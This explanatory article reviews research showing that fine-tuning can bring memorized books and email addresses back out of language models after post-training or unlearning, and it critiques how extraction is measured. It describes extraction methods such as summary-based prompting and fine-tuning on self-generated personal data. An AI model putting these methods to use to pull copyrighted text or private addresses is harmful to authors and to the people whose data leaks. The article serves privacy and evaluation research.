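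For 30 of the 81 books, the models were fine-tuned on other books by the same author. For the remaining 51, which were by 32 other authors, the models were fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's books. After the Murakami training, GPT-4o copied 467 consecutive words of *The Hunger Games* in a single output, compared with a longest run of 26 words from any of the 81 books before fine-tuning. Learning to imitate Murakami would not explain word-for-word copying of other authors. The researchers repeated the test with five randomly chosen pairs of training and test authors. The results for each test book were nearly the same as after training on Murakami, so recall depended mainly on the book being tested.

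The paper's main score is book memorization coverage, the percentage of a book's words that fall within a passage of at least five consecutive words that also appears in at least one output. The score excludes any part of a match that repeats five or more words from the prompt.

Meta publishes the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, so the researchers could test it at several stages of training. Coverage reached 92.0 percent in the base model, which reproduced passages of up to 2,680 words. Coverage was 10.5 to 24.5 percent after instruction tuning and 49.7 to 80.3 percent after further fine-tuning. This pattern would be expected if instruction tuning had suppressed the books without removing them, though how strongly the percentages support this depends on what the coverage score counts.

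### Real novels and synthetic stories

Perhaps any training on the summary task would have had the same effect, whatever the text. To check, the researchers fine-tuned the models on 5,736 short stories written by an AI model, as many examples as in the Murakami data, and tested them on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. The table combines their results for Murakami with the results for synthetic stories that Cooper lists:

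| Model | Fine-tuning text | Coverage | Longest copied run, in words | Runs over 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Synthetic stories | 19.4% | 18 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | Murakami | 72.3% | 425 | 551 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Synthetic stories | 28.2% | 64 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Murakami | 70.8% | 326 | 589 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Synthetic stories | 20.3% | 90 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Murakami | 50.6% | 244 | 142 |

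Fine-tuning on real novels brought back far more long passages than fine-tuning on synthetic stories did. Virginia Woolf's novels, which are in the public domain, worked about as well as Murakami's, so a customer could bring back recall without using any copyrighted text.

The researchers conclude that the fine-tuning text has to overlap with the pretraining data. In their view, learning to write out a novel that the model has already memorized also reactivates its memory of other novels, which a newly written story can't do. This is plausible, but besides being new, the synthetic stories were simpler than the novels and weren't written as literature. Fine-tuning on human novels published after the models were trained would test whether the overlap is necessary. If those novels also restored recall, literary prose would be enough without it.

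Fine-tuning on synthetic stories with no connection to published books still brought back a little real text. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* describes this result as "near-zero extraction" in its conference abstract. That is fair for GPT-4o when counting long runs of copied text, but not for the other two models, which copied up to 64 and 90 consecutive words.

### The case against the headline percentages

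In September 2026, Cooper published a critique of the paper's main claim, that the models reproduced up to 85 to 90 percent of some books. Cooper argued that the claim rests on an invalid measurement. Prospective plaintiffs in copyright cases had been asking about the paper and wanted to cite it as evidence.

The main objection is that five-word matches are too short, compared with the usual minimum of 50 tokens. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* also uses 100 outputs per excerpt, about 100 times as much text as the book itself, which gives a model many chances to produce a short match. A phrase counts as covered if it appears in any one of those outputs, and if it occurs six times in the book, all six places count.

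If a model has a 50 percent chance of choosing each of the author's next words, it has only about a 3 percent chance of matching five particular words in a row in one attempt, but a 96 percent chance of doing so at least once in 100 attempts. For 50 words in a row, the chance in 100 attempts is only about one in $10^{13}$.

The summaries can make this worse by giving away wording. They were about half as long as the excerpts, kept the events in order and often contained exact phrases from the book. The program discards a phrase only if at least five consecutive words of it also appear in the prompt. In an invented example by Cooper, a summary mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and a late walk down to the marsh. The model then writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", which matches the book's wording. All eight words count as memorized because no five of them appear consecutively in the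 summary. GPT-4o was also instructed to use every sentence of the summary in order and skip no detail, which makes such matches more likely.

The results for individual books show how much the score can hide. These are for GPT-4o after fine-tuning on Murakami:

| Book | Coverage before | Coverage after | Longest copied run, in words | Runs over 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Hunger Games* | 9.8% | 79.2% | 467 | 485 |
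| *Between the World and Me* | 4.8% | 53.8% | 354 | 106 |
| *The Love Hypothesis* | 5.2% | 43.0% | 17 | 0 |
| *Beach Read* | 7.2% | 38.0% | 17 | 0 |

GPT-4o produced long passages from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *Between the World and Me* but not from Ali Hazelwood's *The Love Hypothesis*, though coverage alone suggests it memorized Hazelwood's book almost as thoroughly. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, Cooper found coverage between 20 and 51 percent but no run of more than 20 words from the excerpt in the prompt.

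The paper did not repeat the test, with the same fine-tuning, summaries and matching, on books published after the models were trained. Any coverage of those books would have to come from chance or from the summaries. The synthetic stories cannot replace this test because they change only the text used for fine-tuning, and the models probably still saw the tested book in pretraining.

Cooper also objects that the paper doesn't report its costs. At OpenAI's prices, the outputs for GPT-4o alone would have cost between $11,500 and $14,400, or roughly $140 to $180 per book. The outputs mix fragments of the book with invented text, and a user needs the book both to write the summaries and to find the genuine parts. The experiments therefore don't support the suggestion in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that such output could replace the originals. Replacement would matter under US copyright law because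 harm to a book's market weighs against a fair use defense. However, the cost of extracting the text doesn't affect whether it is in the weights.

### The added controls

A later version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* answers some of these objections. It compares pairs of unrelated books and finds an average coverage of 0.90 percent. When it compares each book with the fine-tuned models' outputs for a different book, the average rises to 11.10 percent, so the volume of output produces a noticeable score by chance. Average coverage after fine-tuning was well above this level, at 35.24 percent for the books tested within one author and 48.54 percent for those tested across authors.

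The 11.10 percent in the second comparison measures coincidence but not leakage from the prompt, because a summary of one book can't reveal the wording of another. The missing control is a test on books published after training, each with its own summaries, which would measure both.

The researchers also checked whether summaries that shared more words or meaning with an excerpt led to more copying. Across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model, all correlations were between −0.09 and 0.09. However, they correlated the overlap with the longest match for each excerpt, and Cooper had never attributed long matches to the summaries. The check therefore shows little about the five-word matches that make up most of the score.

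The later version also breaks coverage down by match length. In the tests across authors, 76.6 percent of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6 percent were in runs of 50 or more. Average coverage was 48.54 percent, so about 37 percent of a typical book's words were in the shortest runs and less than 3 percent in the longest. The shortest runs probably include some memorized text, but the score can't show how much.

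Long runs are much stronger evidence, and Cooper accepts them as genuine extraction. Cooper also accepts that fine-tuning can reveal text from earlier training, perhaps a great deal of it in the largest models. Nasr and colleagues had already shown that fine-tuning can do this. The new experiments also show that a task with a plausible commercial use can have the same effect, and that training on one author's work can bring back hundreds of consecutive words by another.

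Of GPT-4o's copied runs of more than 20 words, 39.9 percent came from an excerpt of the book other than the one the prompt described, as did 21.1 percent of Gemini's and 14.3 percent of DeepSeek's. One excerpt of Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* came up in response to 23 different summaries. These runs are hard to explain with the leakage argument, because the prompt described a different scene. They are probably the paper's best evidence that the models retrieved stored wording.

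The three models also had similar coverage for the same books, with correlations of at least 0.90. The researchers attribute this to shared training data, which is probably part of the reason. But all three models worked from summaries of the same excerpts, so some of the agreement may come from the prompts.

### Email addresses that reappear

In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, researchers inserted unique email addresses into Wikipedia text and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the result, so that the model saw each address exactly once, at a known point in training. They saved the model after every tenth of training and prompted each saved version with 25,000 snippets of web text. In some settings, up to a third of the memorization they found involved addresses that they couldn't extract right after the model trained on them but could extract later.

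To test whether these addresses would have surfaced whatever the model trained on next, the researchers repeated the training between first exposure and later extraction for four of them, seven times each, with different data. On average, the address became extractable in only 35.7 percent of the reruns, so the later text affected whether it surfaced.

Next, they removed all training text that contained names resembling those in the addresses. Of 177 addresses that had surfaced late, only 10 still did so, a loss of 94 percent. Merely changing the data might also have lost many of them, since 64 percent of the earlier reruns failed to produce the address. But the loss was much larger this time, which is good evidence that shared names trigger the recall. Someone's address can thus become extractable because a developer later trains the model on documents about other people with similar names.

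The later training data in this experiment was natural text that nobody had designed to reveal anything, but it contained other people's email addresses, so it was similar to the text that came back. The experiment also took place within a single fine-tuning run, so it's weaker evidence about an address that a model saw much earlier, in pretraining.

### A model that never saw the addresses

Email addresses are often easy to guess. If a model knows that Alice Smith works at a certain company and that the company's addresses combine first and last names, it can produce her address without having seen it. Recovery after fine-tuning might therefore reflect better guessing rather than recall. *Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a second model that had never trained on those addresses.

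The researchers taught several small models 3,000 pairs of names and email addresses from a public collection of emails from the energy company Enron. They then trained the models on Wikipedia text, which lowered recall of the addresses. Finally, they fine-tuned each model on name-and-address pairs it had generated itself, without supplying any real addresses. The table shows how many of 100 target addresses GPT-2 Medium produced when asked. The control model was trained the same way, but without the target addresses at any stage.

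| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Had seen the target addresses | 42% | 63% |
| Had never seen them | 13% | 13% |

The control model reached its 13 percent by guessing. Its guesses succeeded partly because the researchers had derived the names from the addresses, so "alice.smith" is easy to guess from "Alice Smith". Fine-tuning didn't improve the control model's guesses, but the model that had seen the addresses produced 21 more addresses after fine-tuning.

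This control is closer than anything in the book experiments, but it has a weakness. The researchers fine-tuned the first model by training adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a model, then attached the same adapters to the control model without training new ones. Because the adapters were trained to fit the first model, they may have worked less well on the control for reasons unrelated to the addresses. Training new adapters on the control model would rule this out.

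The fine-tuning data didn't need to mention the people whose addresses were recovered. When Li and colleagues used data that contained only made-up people and none of the target addresses, recovery still rose from 42 to 57.3 percent in GPT-2 Medium and from 55 to 69 percent in GPT-2 Large. Training on the same kind of answer was enough, as in the relearning experiments, where sentence structure mattered more than topic.

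### Where recovery failed

Li and colleagues then replaced the email addresses with random 12-character strings followed by a fixed domain, so the model could not infer an address from a name. The original model produced 95 percent of the targets. It produced 1 percent after training on Wikipedia text, and still 1 percent after fine-tuning.

The control model didn't improve, so better guessing alone can't explain the recovery. But the results for random strings suggest that the model also needs cues in the name or format, which may let it complete a partial memory. A stored password has no such cues, so this kind of fine-tuning would probably not bring one back. Prose is somewhere in between, because grammar and context make many of its words easier to predict.

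Fine-tuning also failed to bring back addresses after explicit unlearning. The researchers used negative preference optimization (NPO) at two strengths. The milder version left 71.0 percent of the addresses recoverable, and fine-tuning raised this only to 71.3 percent. The stronger version left 32.0 percent recoverable, and fine-tuning didn't change that. Training directly against the addresses may therefore suppress them more durably than training on other text.

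Hu and colleagues, however, brought back text from *Harry Potter* after NPO by training on general facts about its characters. The two experiments used different models, texts and fine-tuning data, so they don't contradict each other. The failure of one recovery method is also weak evidence that the text has been removed. In another test, Li and colleagues used an earlier version of their procedure to recover email addresses outside Enron's own domain. Fine-tuning on the model's own guesses raised recovery only from 46.0 to 46.7 percent, while fine-tuning on 50 real addresses of other people raised it to 80.7 percent. Testing with the guesses alone would have greatly underestimated what could be recovered. The NPO test may have the same problem, because it used only generated data.

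### How training on one text strengthens another

Fine-tuning can make a stored passage more probable without containing any of it, because the same weights help predict many different texts. Li and colleagues describe the condition for this. Let $L_T$ be the model's average loss on a target text $T$, and let $g_T$ and $g_S$ be the gradients for that text and for the fine-tuning text $S$. Training on $S$ with learning rate $\eta$ subtracts $\eta g_S$ from the weights $\theta$, and the loss on $T$ is then at most

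$$L_T(\theta-\eta g_S)\;\le\; L_T(\theta)-\eta\,\langle g_T,g_S\rangle+\frac{\beta\eta^2}{2}\lVert g_S\rVert^2$$

The term $\langle g_T,g_S\rangle$ is the dot product of the two gradients, which is positive when they point in broadly the same direction. The constant $\beta$ limits how quickly the gradient of $L_T$ can change along the way. The loss on the target is certain to fall if

$$\langle g_T,g_S\rangle>\frac{\beta\eta}{2}\lVert g_S\rVert^2$$

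so any positive alignment is enough if the step is small. Eichin and colleagues used the same basic relation to explain forgetting during pretraining.

Part of the direction shared by two email addresses is the form of the answer. Training on one person's address teaches the model to answer a question about a person with an address instead of an encyclopedia sentence, which helps it answer the same question about anyone else. Novels may share directions for dialogue, narration and continuing a scene over several paragraphs.

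Alignment alone doesn't explain why a fine-tuned model reproduces stored text but not unseen text. Practice on one novel should also help the model predict other novels, as the OLMo 2 twin experiment found for scientific papers.

Fine-tuning that improves a model's predictions in general can bring back stored text but not produce unseen text, even if it teaches the model neither, because stored text starts with higher token probabilities. Suppose post-training has lowered a stored passage's average token probability to 0.60, and fine-tuning reduces the loss by 0.37 per token, which multiplies each token's probability by about 1.45. The average rises to 0.87, and the chance of reciting 50 tokens goes from about one in $10^{11}$ to about one in a thousand. If the same fine-tuning helps an unseen passage just as much, its average might rise from 0.25 to 0.36, but the chance of reciting 50 tokens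 of it is still only about one in $10^{22}$.

Li and colleagues measured the alignment in GPT-2 Medium as a cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. They compared several sets of fine-tuning data with the direction that would best restore the target addresses:

| Fine-tuning data | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Generated pairs that ranked lowest | −0.077 |
| Generated pairs chosen at random | 0.029 |
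| Generated pairs that ranked highest | 0.633 |
| Real addresses of other people | 0.805 |

The ranking used only the model's own probabilities, not the correct answers. Real addresses had the best alignment and restored the most recall in the main experiments, as the theory predicts.

The random pairs fit this account less well. They were almost at right angles to the target direction, yet in the main experiment, fine-tuning on randomly chosen pairs raised recovery from 42 to 53 percent. The cosines come from an earlier version of the procedure and describe only the start of fine-tuning. Alignment may improve after a few steps, as the model begins to produce addresses again. The inequality also describes a single step and predicts only a lower loss. For the model to recite the text, the right token must be more likely than the alternatives at every position. The measurements cover only email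 addresses in one small model, so the account remains a hypothesis for passages from books.

### Three explanations

Fine-tuning might make the model continue text again, as it did before post-training. Post-training teaches a model to answer a user, and fine-tuning on long prose may weaken that behavior. The experiment with ChatGPT fits this explanation best, since the researchers set out to undo the assistant's behavior. The same explanation may also account for part of the results with plot summaries. Once a fine-tuned model has written the first dozen words of a memorized page, those words prompt the rest, as in a standard extraction test.

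Fine-tuning GPT-4o on synthetic stories left its longest copied run at 18 words, the same as before fine-tuning. Synthetic stories also train a model to write long prose instead of chatting, so if that change were the whole explanation, they should have restored recall nearly as well as novels did.

Another possibility is that fine-tuning restores access to particular memorized text by strengthening the link between a cue and that text. This would explain why a summary of one scene can bring up a different scene from the same book. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reports that these other excerpts came from the tenth of the book most similar to the prompt 4.4 times as often as expected by chance. This strengthening would also explain why similar names bring back email addresses.

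A model can also infer the missing words from cues, as the control model's 13 percent shows. Such inference probably produced many of the five-word matches in the book experiments, but it can't plausibly produce 400 consecutive words of a novel.

These explanations have different consequences for testing. If the text came only from inference, its return would not show whether post-training had removed anything. If fine-tuning mainly restores text continuation, an evaluator can find most of the stored text by testing the base model, or by giving the assistant plain text without chat markers. If it reopens access to memories, those tests may miss passages that come back only after fine-tuning, so the evaluator has to fine-tune the model as well. The return of long passages in GPT-4o probably involves both restored continuation and reopened access, and in either case post-training had left the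 wording in the weights.

Researchers could learn more from an open model such as Llama 3.1 405B by measuring the probability it gives each token in a book, without chat markers, before instruction tuning, after it, and again after fine-tuning. If the probabilities are still high after instruction tuning, then instruction tuning changed only how the model responds. If they fall and then recover after fine-tuning, instruction tuning weakened the memory itself and fine-tuning strengthened it again. The second pattern would also fit the code model StarCoder2, whose exact recall dropped and then partly returned during a single fine-tuning run on other files.

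The evidence gives little indication of how often recall returns by accident. The book experiments used 100 outputs per excerpt and summaries written from the book itself, so they show what a determined tester can find. A customer who fine-tunes a model to write product descriptions may never see a memorized page. But a company that builds a fiction-writing tool would use training data similar to the data in the experiments, and its users might receive long copied passages without recognizing them.

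A company that sells access to a model can at least screen the fine-tuned version's outputs. Google's service, for example, sometimes returned an empty answer along with the title of the book Gemini had begun to recite. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't control who fine-tunes the model or on what. Only a guarantee from pretraining still holds then, because the post-processing property of differential privacy covers any later fine-tuning that doesn't use the protected text.
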